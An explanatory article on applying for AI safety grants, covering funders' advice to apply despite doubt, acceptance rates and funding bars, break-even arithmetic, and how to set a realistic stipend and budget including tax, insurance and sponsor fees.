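# Grantmakers' advice on AI safety funding: apply even if unsure, and ask for a realistic salary

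## The funders and what they tell applicants

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Many people in the field work for AI companies, universities or nonprofits. Others have no employer and live on grants from philanthropic funds. A grant supports someone for a few weeks or months, occasionally for a year or two, while they carry out a project, retrain, or try an idea that might grow into an organisation. Grantmakers, who assess applications and decide or recommend which to fund, have urged hesitant people to apply since at least 2019. Less often and less plainly, they have encouraged applicants to ask for as much money as the work needs, including realistic pay.

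### Grants in place of a salary

From 2017 to August 2026, many of the smallest grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations that a handful of mostly part-time managers gave away. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. EA Funds says the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, an aim its supporters call longtermist. In its last years, the fund focused mostly on reducing risks from AI.

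The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600, in the year to March 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh of the fund told donors later that year. Grant sizes varied widely. The grants in the fund's payout report (2023) include $745 for a place on a machine learning safety course, $1,200 for forty hours' work on a paper about governing AI through computing power, and $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

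The part of such a grant that pays for the grantee's own time is called a stipend. It resembles a salary, and the managers expected full-time work for it, but Parikh pointed out in the same report that it comes without an employer's health insurance, office or operations support, and is usually less secure. Costs beyond pay, such as office space, equipment, insurance and administration, are called overheads, and a person without an employer has to find money for them.

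In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, Adam Gleave, then one of its managers, explained why the fund paid individuals when it could instead give the money to organisations that hire them. He said employers avoid risky hires because dismissing people is bad for morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. Funded independent work lets an unproven person build a portfolio that an employer can judge. Most grants to individuals were therefore for career changes or one-off projects, and the bar for renewing them was higher. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone for long, and he wanted a good case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Asya Bergal, another manager, was keener on independent work, partly because there were so few entry-level jobs in AI safety.

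Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a far larger funder with a paid staff. It recommends grants to wealthy donors, above all to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff find most of their grantees themselves. On a 2023 application page, Open Philanthropy warned that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals, but it "strongly" encouraged people to apply to programmes that were open to applications.

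### From application to decision

The LTFF first sorted applications quickly, removing about 40% as out of scope or clearly too weak. One fund manager, the principal investigator, took charge of each remaining application. This manager read it closely, often questioned the applicant or referees, weighed the likely benefits and harms against the cost, and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average passed a threshold, the fund made the grant.

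That threshold was the LTFF's working version of a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. It changed with the money available. Zhang and Parikh put it at 2.0 to 2.5 historically and 2.9 in mid-2023. If the principal investigator scored a project at 3.5 and a colleague scored it at 2.0, the average of 2.75 would earn a grant under the old bar but not the new one. The advice to apply anyway is mainly for marginal applicants, whose chance of funding is uncertain because they are near the bar. According to Zhang and Parikh, managers scored precisely only near the threshold, since a more precise score would not have changed an obvious yes or no.

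The principal investigator reviewed and adjusted the applicant's budget, and then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant got an answer in 29 days. Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she guessed that this change had considerably increased the fund's impact by bringing in opportunities it would otherwise have missed.

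Although the LTFF has ended, its scoring method is still used at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some former LTFF managers make grants part-time. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3, and a separate due-diligence review after approval.

### The call to apply

An early example dates from February 2019, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) extended their deadline by a week. They called that round a particularly good one to apply to because a large donation had more than doubled the fund's money, to about $1.2 million.

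Evan Hubinger made a different argument two years later. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whom the LTFF had newly appointed as a manager, wrote in *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* (2021) that many grants he would have liked to make "never cross our desk". Potential applicants found the fund too intimidating, or did not realise that it would pay for their idea. This is self-screening: people reject themselves before a grantmaker can. Hubinger invited anyone with an idea and no plans to apply anywhere to send him a private message, and gave four examples of requests that he was often excited about and rarely saw:

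- a financial cushion for someone who wants to move into longtermist work but would struggle to afford the change;
- money for someone already in such work to spend on things that save time;
- support for a project that the applicant wants to be free to drop for another one midway;
- an ambitious project that costs more than the LTFF's usual grants.

Hubinger added that EA Funds could support essentially anyone, including people with another job, people without a degree and school pupils. When EA Funds announced in 2021 that people could apply at any time, it offered to consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. Hubinger's diagnosis is plausible, but it is an insider's impression. No fund has a record of applications that people never sent, so he could not say how many good ones it had lost.

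Michael Aird was blunter in the advice he wrote for applicants in 2021, when he was a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that pays for projects supporting the effective altruism community. His first point was "Apply!", which he called the most important thing he had to say. He said he was not speaking officially for EA Funds, but he expected most of his advice to hold for the LTFF too.

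In 2023, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had to repeat the invitation to apply. Their legal team had asked for a statement of eligibility in the payout report, and the statement's wording seemed to exclude people with long careers behind them. The fund explained in a follow-up comment that parts of the text were a compromise with other parties in the organisation, and that everyone with a relevant project was welcome to apply.

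Open Philanthropy's most explicit encouragement to apply came in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered 21 areas of technical AI safety research. The staff planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and said that more was available if the applications were good enough. They wanted to hear from experts and from researchers who had barely thought about the subject. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, a 300-word outline, and the staff expected to reply within two weeks. They then invited applicants with promising outlines to send a full proposal with a budget, and aimed to decide within roughly two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

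The staff asked researchers to "have a low bar for submitting" these outlines. They were happy to receive one even from someone unsure of accepting the money, such as an academic who might go into industry instead. One reason they gave was that the call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. A low bar for submitting did not mean a low bar for funding. The staff starred eight of the 21 areas as favourites and marked three as having a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. New organisations also faced a higher bar. The form stayed open for three months after the closing date of 15 April 2025, mainly for people whom the staff had asked to revise their outlines. Others could still submit late but faced a high bar.

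Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, also encouraged people to apply, but in a much narrower field. Writing in a personal capacity after the US elections of November 2024, he discussed policy groups on the political right that want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. His team had searched for years and found only a few projects above its funding bar. He argued that good projects were scarcer than money, so anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group should do it and apply. He could not promise approval, but said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. A critic in the same discussion replied that Open Philanthropy did not meet most of the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by it and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser asked the critic to send those people to the open call. If the critic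 was right, encouraging people to apply through a public notice will not reach everyone it is meant for.

### The thinner record on pay

The same grantmakers were far less direct about pay. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call lists salaries for applicants and their collaborators among the costs a project grant can cover. It contains no advice on how high those salaries should be and no suggestion that applicants raise them or add overheads.

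In their 2023 report, the LTFF's managers wrote that a common yardstick for setting stipends is roughly 70% of what the grantee would earn for similar work at a company in the same place. This explains what managers do with a budget once they receive it, but applicants still have to work out what to request. One reader of Zhang and Parikh's post that year asked whether independent researchers "ask for enough" and how much harm there was in asking for too much.

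Hubinger came closer to telling people to ask for more. His examples were a financial cushion, time-saving purchases and an unusually large project, all of which a cautious applicant might leave out. Aird also suggested considering whether a larger sum would achieve more. But both were writing about the purpose and scale of a grant, and neither said what rate of pay would be appropriate.

The plainest and most informal warning against asking for too little appears in the discussion below *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announced a grant round on a new public funding platform. A volunteer with a full-time job wrote that $5,000 would not help, because they could switch to AI safety work only with enough money to leave the job. They were told to ask for the minimum that would let them leave, for example $30,000 for six months, and to treat anything less as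 no grant at all. This advice rules out requests too small to get the work done, but the minimum may be well below a realistic salary.

### Where individuals can apply in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the source of much of this advice, has closed. Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that other funders now make many grants of the same kind, and that the managers had other valuable things to do with their time. Some of the grants he had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also been legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. The managers were still considering pending applications,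 and had shared them with another platform, Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed.

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists individuals first among the intended grantees. The team prioritizes quick replies but warned that its first months would be slower.

At Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely, so there is no single pot of money or threshold for funding. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to what they are giving that round. Lightcone Commons launched with about $20 million expected for its first round, and by November 2026 it had decided that round and was taking new applications. Individuals whose work counts as charitable receive fiscal sponsorship, in which an established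 charity takes in the money and passes it on. The applicant guide in Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* warns that paying people in Russia or India is close to impossible, and that evaluators and funders may show an application to outsiders.

Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists no direct replacement for the 2025 technical call. It does list *Project Tailwind*, which is for founders, and a programme for building up the field. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which introduced the field-building programme, describes it as not mainly for direct research. A person who wants a stipend for their own technical project will therefore usually fit the Transformative AI Fund or Lightcone Commons better.

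| Programme | What an individual can seek money for | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Early-stage projects and training, mostly on catastrophic risks from AI | Always open; typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | Projects of any legal form, charitable or not | Rounds planned about every three months; applicants can edit after submitting |
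| Career development and transition funding (Coefficient Giving) | Graduate study, professional training or self-study towards a career reducing global catastrophic risks | Any career stage |
| Capacity-building on transformative AI (Coefficient Giving) | Professional networks, help for newcomers, contributions to public debate | Full-time or part-time projects |
| Project Tailwind (Coefficient Giving) | Starting a new AI safety organisation | For founders |

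The grantmaking.ai round offered individuals $5,000 to $50,000 each from a total of $1 million, with decisions due by 28 July 2026. Projects posted on the platform can still find other donors, and Lightcone Commons looks for candidates there, so a proposal may reach evaluators its author never applied to.

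## Deciding whether to apply

An application takes a few hours and will probably fail. Grantmakers still advise people who doubt their chances to apply, because they think such people overestimate the effort and underestimate the odds. Whether a particular person should apply depends on how long the application would take, how likely they are to get a grant, and what they would do without one.

### The case against self-screening

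Michael Aird (2021), in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, made "Apply!" his first piece of advice for three reasons. Applying should be quick, good applications were scarcer than money, and a project worth funding could do a lot of good. He estimated that writing an application should take under two hours, not counting time spent planning, and some successful applicants had spent ten minutes. Many people took more than two hours, which he thought unnecessary because a fund manager who liked an idea would ask about anything unclear.

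Applicants are also bad at predicting what they will get. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* (Aird and Akash, 2022) argues that people often spend as long deciding whether to apply for a job, grant or course as the first form would take, typically 30 to 120 minutes. In a comment below the post, Aird described applying for about 20 jobs in 2019. He got two offers, both for jobs he would have skipped if he had ruled out everything that seemed a poor fit. A recruiter for Open Philanthropy added that finalists often say they are surprised to have got so far. These stories come from people who applied and did well, so they cannot show how often applicants are right to doubt themselves.

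After an LTFF manager posted rough acceptance figures for 2023, someone considering applying to the fund said they would have guessed a rate ten times lower. Some people also misjudge whether they are eligible. In *When in doubt, apply*, Vaidehi mentions a grantee who believed for months that they were ineligible, until a conversation corrected them.

Asya Bergal gave newcomers a further reason to apply. When someone with a physics doctorate asked how she would judge a person with no record in AI safety, she said she did not expect newcomers to have one. She thought paying a smart person to test their fit for the field was a very good use of money, because if they turned out to be good, she had in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. Her bar for such people was therefore lower than for a specific research proposal from someone she already knew.

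Suppose a six-month trial costs $40,000 and one trial in five leads to a career in the field. The funder then spends $200,000 for each researcher gained, roughly two years of a typical LTFF stipend, and the field may get decades of work. This calculation overstates the grant's value if some of those people would have entered the field anyway, and it leaves out the cost of funding their later work. An informal check on about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF found that at least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, but without a comparison group, it's unclear how many would have done such work without the money.

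Small grants sometimes start organisations too. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the funding platform Manifund gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and such success is far from typical. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing, and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

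### The break-even chance

An application is worth making if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of a grant, G is the gain from the grant over the applicant's next-best option, and C is the cost of the time spent applying. The break-even chance is C ÷ G. Two hours at $50 an hour cost $100, so against a gain of $10,000 the applicant breaks even at a 1% chance.

The gain is usually much smaller than the grant. Someone who leaves a $30,000 job for a $40,000 stipend gets only $10,000 more. They may also value the work itself, and for people who apply to reduce catastrophic risks, that could be the larger part of the gain. The table shows the break-even chance for other gains and amounts of time, still valuing time at $50 an hour.

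| Time spent applying | Gain of $2,000 | Gain of $10,000 | Gain of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 hours | 100% | 20% | 4% |

A two-hour form is worth filling in if there is almost any realistic chance of funding, but a proposal that takes a week is worth writing only if the applicant has good odds or a lot to gain.

Funders can reduce the time applicants spend by asking for a short outline first. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first funding round of its Alignment Project. It invited full applications for 101 of them and funded 60. If the outline took four hours and the full application another 40, an average applicant, with about a one-in-eight chance of reaching the second stage, would expect to spend nine hours. They would break even if winning a grant were worth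 about $6,000 to them, compared with about $29,000 if everyone had to write the full application at the start.

### Acceptance rates

The LTFF's acceptance rate rose from 16% in 2020 to 30% in the year to March 2023, when the fund gave away about $9.1 million. The rate then fell, which the manager who posted the 2023 figures attributed to the higher funding bar and, probably, more spam. More recent rates come from programmes with different remits. The Alignment Project funds alignment research, while ACX Grants, run through the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports projects in many fields. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that some had missed out because the programme lacked money, had conflicts of interest, or could not assess the idea in enough depth.

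| Programme and period | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| LTFF, 2023 | about 911 | 196 | 22% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| UK AISI Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | under 8% |

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a high bar, because the rate depends heavily on who applies. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until its collapse, accepted something like 4% of applications in 2022, but the same LTFF manager thought the fund's bar was, if anything, well below the LTFF's in 2023.

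For the same reason, a hesitant applicant should not take the average as their own chance. Suppose 30 of 100 applications succeed, and a first sort removes 40 of them, since the LTFF's removed about 40%. If 25 of the remaining 60 are strong enough to be almost certain of a grant, the other 35 are competing for five grants and have a 14% chance. The figure of 25 is invented. With only 15 near-certain grants, the others would have a 33% chance, close to the average. But the more grants go to obviously strong candidates, the more the average overstates a marginal candidate's chance.

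The 2023 count, by contrast, understates the success rate because it treats withdrawn applications as failures, although some of those applicants had probably found money elsewhere. Even at a 14% success rate, applying for a $10,000 gain is well worth two hours of work, but not 40.

### How the funding bar moved

When Aird wrote in 2021 that good applications were scarcer than money, the LTFF's threshold was a score of 2.0, its lowest in recent years. Applications were already increasing, from about 18 a month in 2020 to an average of 73 a month in the year to March 2023. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, the LTFF raised its threshold to 2.5 because it expected less money for longtermist work as a whole. It raised the threshold again in mid-2023, to 2.9, because the fund itself was short of cash.

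Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, showed donors what these numbers meant. They ranked six months of real applications by score, worked out how far different budgets would stretch, and blended real cases into fictional ones:

- With about $1 million for six months, the fund could pay a researcher with a machine learning doctorate $120,000 for a year's work on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.
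- With $5 million, which matched the 2.5 threshold, it could also give a talented recent master's graduate $75,000 for nine months' work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher.
- Only with $7.5 million, which matched the old threshold of 2.0, could it give $85,000 to a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier funded retraining had produced no substantial results.

The 2.9 threshold fell between the first two budgets, so the master's graduate might have missed out in mid-2023.

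Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant: a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants a stipend for independent research. Their mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have scored just above the bar before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards, so the outcome could depend on when the person applied.

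Other funders were short of money too. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests in 2023. One of its evaluators identified $15 million to $20 million of grants worth making but expected to have only $5 million to $10 million to give out. In late 2024, the LTFF said it would make fewer career-change grants to people just starting out. It preferred mid-career people and those who already had some training, such as graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

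By February 2025, the LTFF had returned from rolling applications to fixed rounds. In *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), one of its managers urged people to submit a quick application within 24 hours, and said there had never been a better time to work on AI safety projects, partly because funders were willing to pay for them. But *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which relies partly on guesswork, estimates that the LTFF itself gave only about $3 million in 2025, a third of what it gave in the year to March 2023. It also estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026.

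More money may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. Nathan Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, already sensed a return to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022, which ended abruptly when FTX failed.

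Money is therefore more plentiful in 2026 for the field as a whole, but this is less clearly true for an individual who wants $30,000. Coefficient Giving still finds most of its grantees itself. The Transformative AI Fund, which says organisations are now scarcer than money, started with only about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000 until it raises more. Competition may also have grown. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalled that evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, had more money to give in 2026 and "much better funding opportunities". A two-hour application is still worthwhile at a 5% chance of a $10,000 gain, so how selective funders are makes little difference to that decision. It matters far more to someone who has to write a long proposal or plans to live on the grant.

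### Objections and replies

Every weak application takes up an assessor's time. When Bergal stepped down as the LTFF's chair in 2023, its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and she thought the fund's structure did not suit the number of applications it received. A manager working five hours a week would need more than three years to spend an hour on each of 878 applications. Weak applications also make other applicants wait longer for an answer.

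Aird and Akash replied that assessors spend little time on applicants who do not look promising. They guessed that employers would welcome anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of taking the job. Aird, who had assessed many grant applications, added that a 75% chance of the applicant pulling out only reduces the application's expected value to the funder to a quarter. This is a good answer for relevant applicants who are unsure, but it does not excuse applications that are plainly out of scope. If the LTFF's first sort took ten minutes for each application it removed, those applications would have taken nearly 60 hours a year.

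The more personal objection is that applying can take the place of useful work. Pauliina (2025), in *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, described about seven months spent mostly on applications for AI safety jobs and fellowships. Pauliina came to think that this was practice at looking competent rather than at being useful. The post recommends choosing a risk to reduce, finding out who already works on it, and offering them specific help for free. It is aimed at people who

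- expect dangerous AI soon;
- have struggled to find a position;
- can motivate themselves;
- have enough money to manage without pay.

Much of the discussion below the post was about that last condition. Commenters pointed out that people with children, student debt or no family support cannot work unpaid, and that some had felt pressured to quit jobs or degrees. Several suggested working a few hours a week alongside a paid job instead. One proposed spending 80% of one's time on projects and 20% on applications. Another warned that beginners in lobbying and policy could do harm by simply getting to work. Pauliina accepted some of this and said the post was not meant to stop people from applying if they had good reason to expect success.

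The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and the hours each application takes matter more than the number of applications. Aird and Akash recommended about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for everyone else, and thought 50 was probably too many. At two hours each, 20 applications would take one working week. But in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an anonymous jobseeker estimated that 20 applications had taken seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or about 15 hours each, and had produced no offer. Some of those job applications involved long tests and interviews, and most grant applications require less work.

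Encouraging people to apply can also mislead them. A funder benefits if one application among hundreds is unexpectedly excellent, but the unsuccessful applicants lose the time they spent applying. If the 612 people whom ACX Grants turned down in 2025 each spent two hours applying, they spent about 30 working weeks in total. One participant in the discussion of Pauliina's post objected to employers who urge people to apply without every qualification when the real chance is below 1%. They wanted organisations to publish past applicant numbers and the deciding factors, and to use first forms that take under 15 minutes. This seems the right remedy, because published rates would deter some people with almost no chance and encourage those who, like the prospective LTFF applicant, had underestimated the rate tenfold.

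### When not to apply

A person should skip an application if they would not do the work even if funded. Vaidehi suggests applying for a job only if the chance of accepting it is at least 25%, which is stricter than the 10% Aird and Akash had in mind. A lower threshold is defensible for grants when the first form is short, and Open Philanthropy explicitly welcomed people who were unsure in its 2025 call. Applying does not commit anyone to leaving a job, so a person with dependants can apply first and resign only once the money is certain.

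It is also right not to apply when a project is outside the funder's remit. The LTFF considered work on pandemics and nuclear war, but the Transformative AI Fund currently supports such work only where it overlaps with AI. Applicants who are unsure can ask the funder, which is better than changing the project to fit. Zhang and Parikh discouraged applicants from copying the stronger examples in their post because they did not expect it to improve the chance of a grant or the resulting work.

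Zhang and Parikh wrote that the LTFF would refuse a project it expected to do more harm than good, however much money the fund had. Someone who suspects this of their own plan needs advice before seeking funding. A proposal fails the break-even test if it takes long to write, is unlikely to succeed and would bring only a modest gain, especially if the applicant could spend the same week on a small piece of the work itself.

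## Setting the salary and the rest of the budget

Applicants have to decide what salary to request, often without ever having worked for themselves. In 2023 the LTFF's managers explained that they assessed requested salaries by starting from what the person could earn elsewhere. Many applicants instead start from the least they can live on.

### The 70% rule

Caleb Parikh described the method in an appendix to the fund's 2023 payout report. Once a manager had decided that an applicant was worth funding, a common procedure was to:

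1. estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to do it;
2. compare the amount requested with 70% of that salary;
3. grant the request if the two were close;
4. otherwise consider raising or lowering it, taking into account the applicant's track record and anything else that affected what was reasonable.

The 70% figure was a rule of thumb, used especially for new and unproven grantees. Parikh added that managers were more likely to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low. If 70% of industry pay came to $50,000 for the period, an applicant who asked for $70,000 might well get less, but one who asked for $30,000 would probably get only that.

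A guest manager of the LTFF described some exceptions to its norm of paying 70% of market salary. The fund probably wouldn't pay $210,000 a year to someone who could earn $300,000. For someone who could earn only $50,000, paying the full amount or even more seemed more reasonable. The manager also considered the quality of the research, the local cost of living and whether the person had a family to support. Grantees whose first grant went well sometimes moved up to full market pay. The fund had no firm ceiling, since it paid Alexander Turner $220,000 for a year.

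### Why pay well, and why stop short of market pay

Parikh thought that many grantees could easily get jobs in big technology companies or finance, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Smaller grants would push some of them into those jobs, and the field would lose their work. He also pointed out that grantees go without benefits and job security. He had the impression that the LTFF probably paid less than established AI safety organisations did.

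The discount left more money for other projects, but the guest manager said the reason for it was basically to deter "grifters", people who want the money more than the work. It is a crude filter, because someone who intends to do very little loses nothing by accepting 70% of a good salary, while a committed person with children or debts may have to turn it down. Checking on the work is a more direct safeguard. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, which pay people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, require brief weekly updates on what the grantee has produced.

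### Pay in 2026

The fund that had this rule has closed, and the main programmes for individuals don't publish a replacement. EA Funds gives no formula for pay at the Transformative AI Fund. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 and agrees the amount and duration with each grantee based on their plan and needs. It has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* asks for an approximate budget of no more than half a page. The programme looks for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions. It may change a grant if the grantee receives other income.

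These funders seem to give more weight to need than the LTFF did. Former LTFF managers who make grants elsewhere may still have 70% in mind, but an applicant can't count on it. That percentage is still a sensible starting point if the applicant explains it, and one sentence is enough to name the job they could get, what it pays in their city and the discount they applied. A funder who thinks the salary is wrong can then question a specific part of the explanation.

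### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher in the United States could earn $150,000 a year in industry. Seventy per cent of that is $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months, which covers only the researcher's time.

Applicants can easily forget to budget for tax. In *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, Julia Wise (2022) warned that grantees will probably pay significantly more tax than employees, because a self-employed person makes both the employer's and the employee's contributions. In the US, self-employment tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of net earnings, while an employee pays 7.65% of wages. On $52,500 the difference is about $3,400. A grantee needs about $4,000 to make up for it, because the extra money is taxed too. Both grantees and employees also owe ordinary income tax.

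Tax rules for grants differ between countries. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* explains that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income, and that many do not require people to declare a grant that pays only for project expenses. EA Funds invites applicants to budget for a tax adviser if they need one.

Wise's checklist also includes health insurance, loan repayments, equipment, travel and a reserve for unexpected bills. Young Americans lose coverage under their parents' health insurance at 26. Wise also suggests short-term disability insurance, which replaces income for roughly one to six months if the grantee can't work. Most policies cover pregnancy only if the policy began before the pregnancy, and many exclude pregnancy-related leave for the first 9 or 12 months. Someone who hopes to have a child during or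 soon after a grant may therefore need to buy a policy well in advance.

The table adds some of these costs to the stipend. The figures for insurance, office space, computing and tax advice are assumptions, so applicants should replace them with local quotes.

| Item | Cost for six months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $52,500 | 70% of $150,000 a year |
| Extra self-employment tax | $4,000 | US rates |
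| Health insurance | $3,600 | $600 a month, assumed |
| Desk in a shared office | $2,400 | $400 a month, assumed |
| Computing | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Tax advice | $500 | Assumed |
| Total | $66,000 | |

Computing costs vary most from project to project. The LTFF once granted $11,300 just for computing to fine-tune language models for an interpretability challenge, while someone writing about policy may need no computing budget.

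A funder might object that the stipend should already cover tax and insurance. Parikh cited the lack of benefits as a reason for the size of the LTFF's grants, and a grantee of the EA Infrastructure Fund guessed that the fund's generous pay was partly meant for such costs. Listing tax and insurance separately lets the funder decide. If the funder removes both, the $52,500 stipend is equivalent to an employee's salary of about $45,500, or 61% of industry pay.

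The budget also needs some slack. A prospective applicant who asked EA Funds how much to request was advised to estimate how long it would take to test the project's main assumptions and get some early results, then perhaps add one to three months. In this example, each extra month costs about $10,400, excluding any additional computing.

#### Fees and overheads

If the charity acting as fiscal sponsor keeps a percentage of the grant, the sum to request is

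R = N ÷ (1 − f)

where N is the amount the project needs and f is the sponsor's fee as a share of the grant. With a 10% fee, the researcher would need to ask for $73,333 to receive $66,000. Simply adding 10% would give $72,600, and the sponsor's fee would leave $65,340.

Applicants can start by checking who pays any fees on a grant. Lightcone Commons charges a 3% platform fee, and evaluators receive 2% of the grants they recommend. When the Long-Term Future Fund decided to distribute money through the platform, Lightcone waived both fees on the fund's contribution, which suggests that donors normally pay them.

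Universities often charge overheads to pay for their general administration. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits these to 10% of a project's direct costs, so a university could add at most $6,600 to this budget. It could not charge overheads on money it passed to a subcontractor.

#### The same project for $25,000

A cautious applicant might ask for $25,000 instead. Insurance, the desk, computing and tax advice would take $9,500 of that. The remaining $15,500 would cover six months' work before tax, about a fifth of what the researcher could earn in industry. A manager following the LTFF's method would notice the gap but might not close it. If the researcher then had to find paid work after three months, the project the funder paid for would be only half finished.

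The same request could be realistic from someone else. A person who could earn $60,000 a year where they live would get $21,000 for six months at 70% of that salary, leaving $4,000 for other costs. As Wise noted, some people ask for more than makes sense and others are too frugal, so they need different advice.

### Asking for more than one amount

Asking for more money can hurt an applicant's chances, because funders want as much value as possible for each dollar. When a grant cost twice as much as one that was only just worth making, one LTFF manager often asked whether two of the borderline grants would be better. By this test, the $66,000 project has to be worth at least as much as two borderline $33,000 projects, and an applicant near the funding bar could be rejected for asking for too much.

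This is less of a danger in practice than it sounds. Under the procedure Parikh described, managers set the stipend after deciding that the person was worth funding. Michael Aird wrote that EA Funds approved many projects in a smaller version than the applicant had requested, and some in a larger one. He expected managers to suggest a smaller version rather than reject a good project, unless the request was ridiculously large or the applicant should obviously have started with a pilot.

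Aird suggested giving the funder a choice. An applicant could write that their priority was $3,000 for a laptop, but that with $10,000 they could also do something else useful, and explain what. The researcher in the worked example could offer two versions:

- three months for about $33,000, enough to produce a first result;
- six months for $66,000, enough to finish and write up the project.

Both versions pay the researcher at the same rate. Offering all six months' work for $33,000 would invite the funder to underpay. The applicant must also be willing to accept the smaller version, since the funder may choose it.

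One grantmaker said that a decent fraction of applicants already submitted several budgets. Managers were comfortable adjusting the amounts, but they worried about underfunding projects and making offers that grantees wanted to refuse but felt they couldn't. A grant recipient replied that they would much rather get 30% of their request than be rejected. In the worked budget, 30% would be $19,800, less than two months of the researcher's costs. That could pay for a small pilot, but not for someone to leave their job and do the project as planned.

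### What grantees received

The LTFF's list of grants for 2022 and early 2023 shows how widely stipends varied. Six-month stipends for one person ranged from $6,000, for full-time study and research by someone who also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires, to $69,940 for independent work on AI governance and strategy. Among 18 such stipends from October 2022 to April 2023, the median was about $27,500. Longer grants varied too:

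| Length and purpose | Grant |
|---|---|
| 12 months, research on the assumptions behind AI alignment and forecasting | $7,645 |
| 12 months, alignment research | $96,000 |
| 12 months, ways to make language models useful for alignment research | $120,000 |
| 18 months, independent alignment research and study | $30,000 |
| 2 years, mathematical research on alignment | $100,000 |

A stipend of $27,500 for six months would be 70% of an industry salary of about $79,000. That is hard to reconcile with Parikh's description of grantees who could easily get highly paid technology jobs. Some may have lived in cheap places, been too junior for such jobs, or had other income. Others may have asked for too little. The list doesn't include the amounts people requested or the salaries managers thought they could earn, so it's unclear which explanations apply. For the same reason, the median isn't a reliable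 guide to how much to request.

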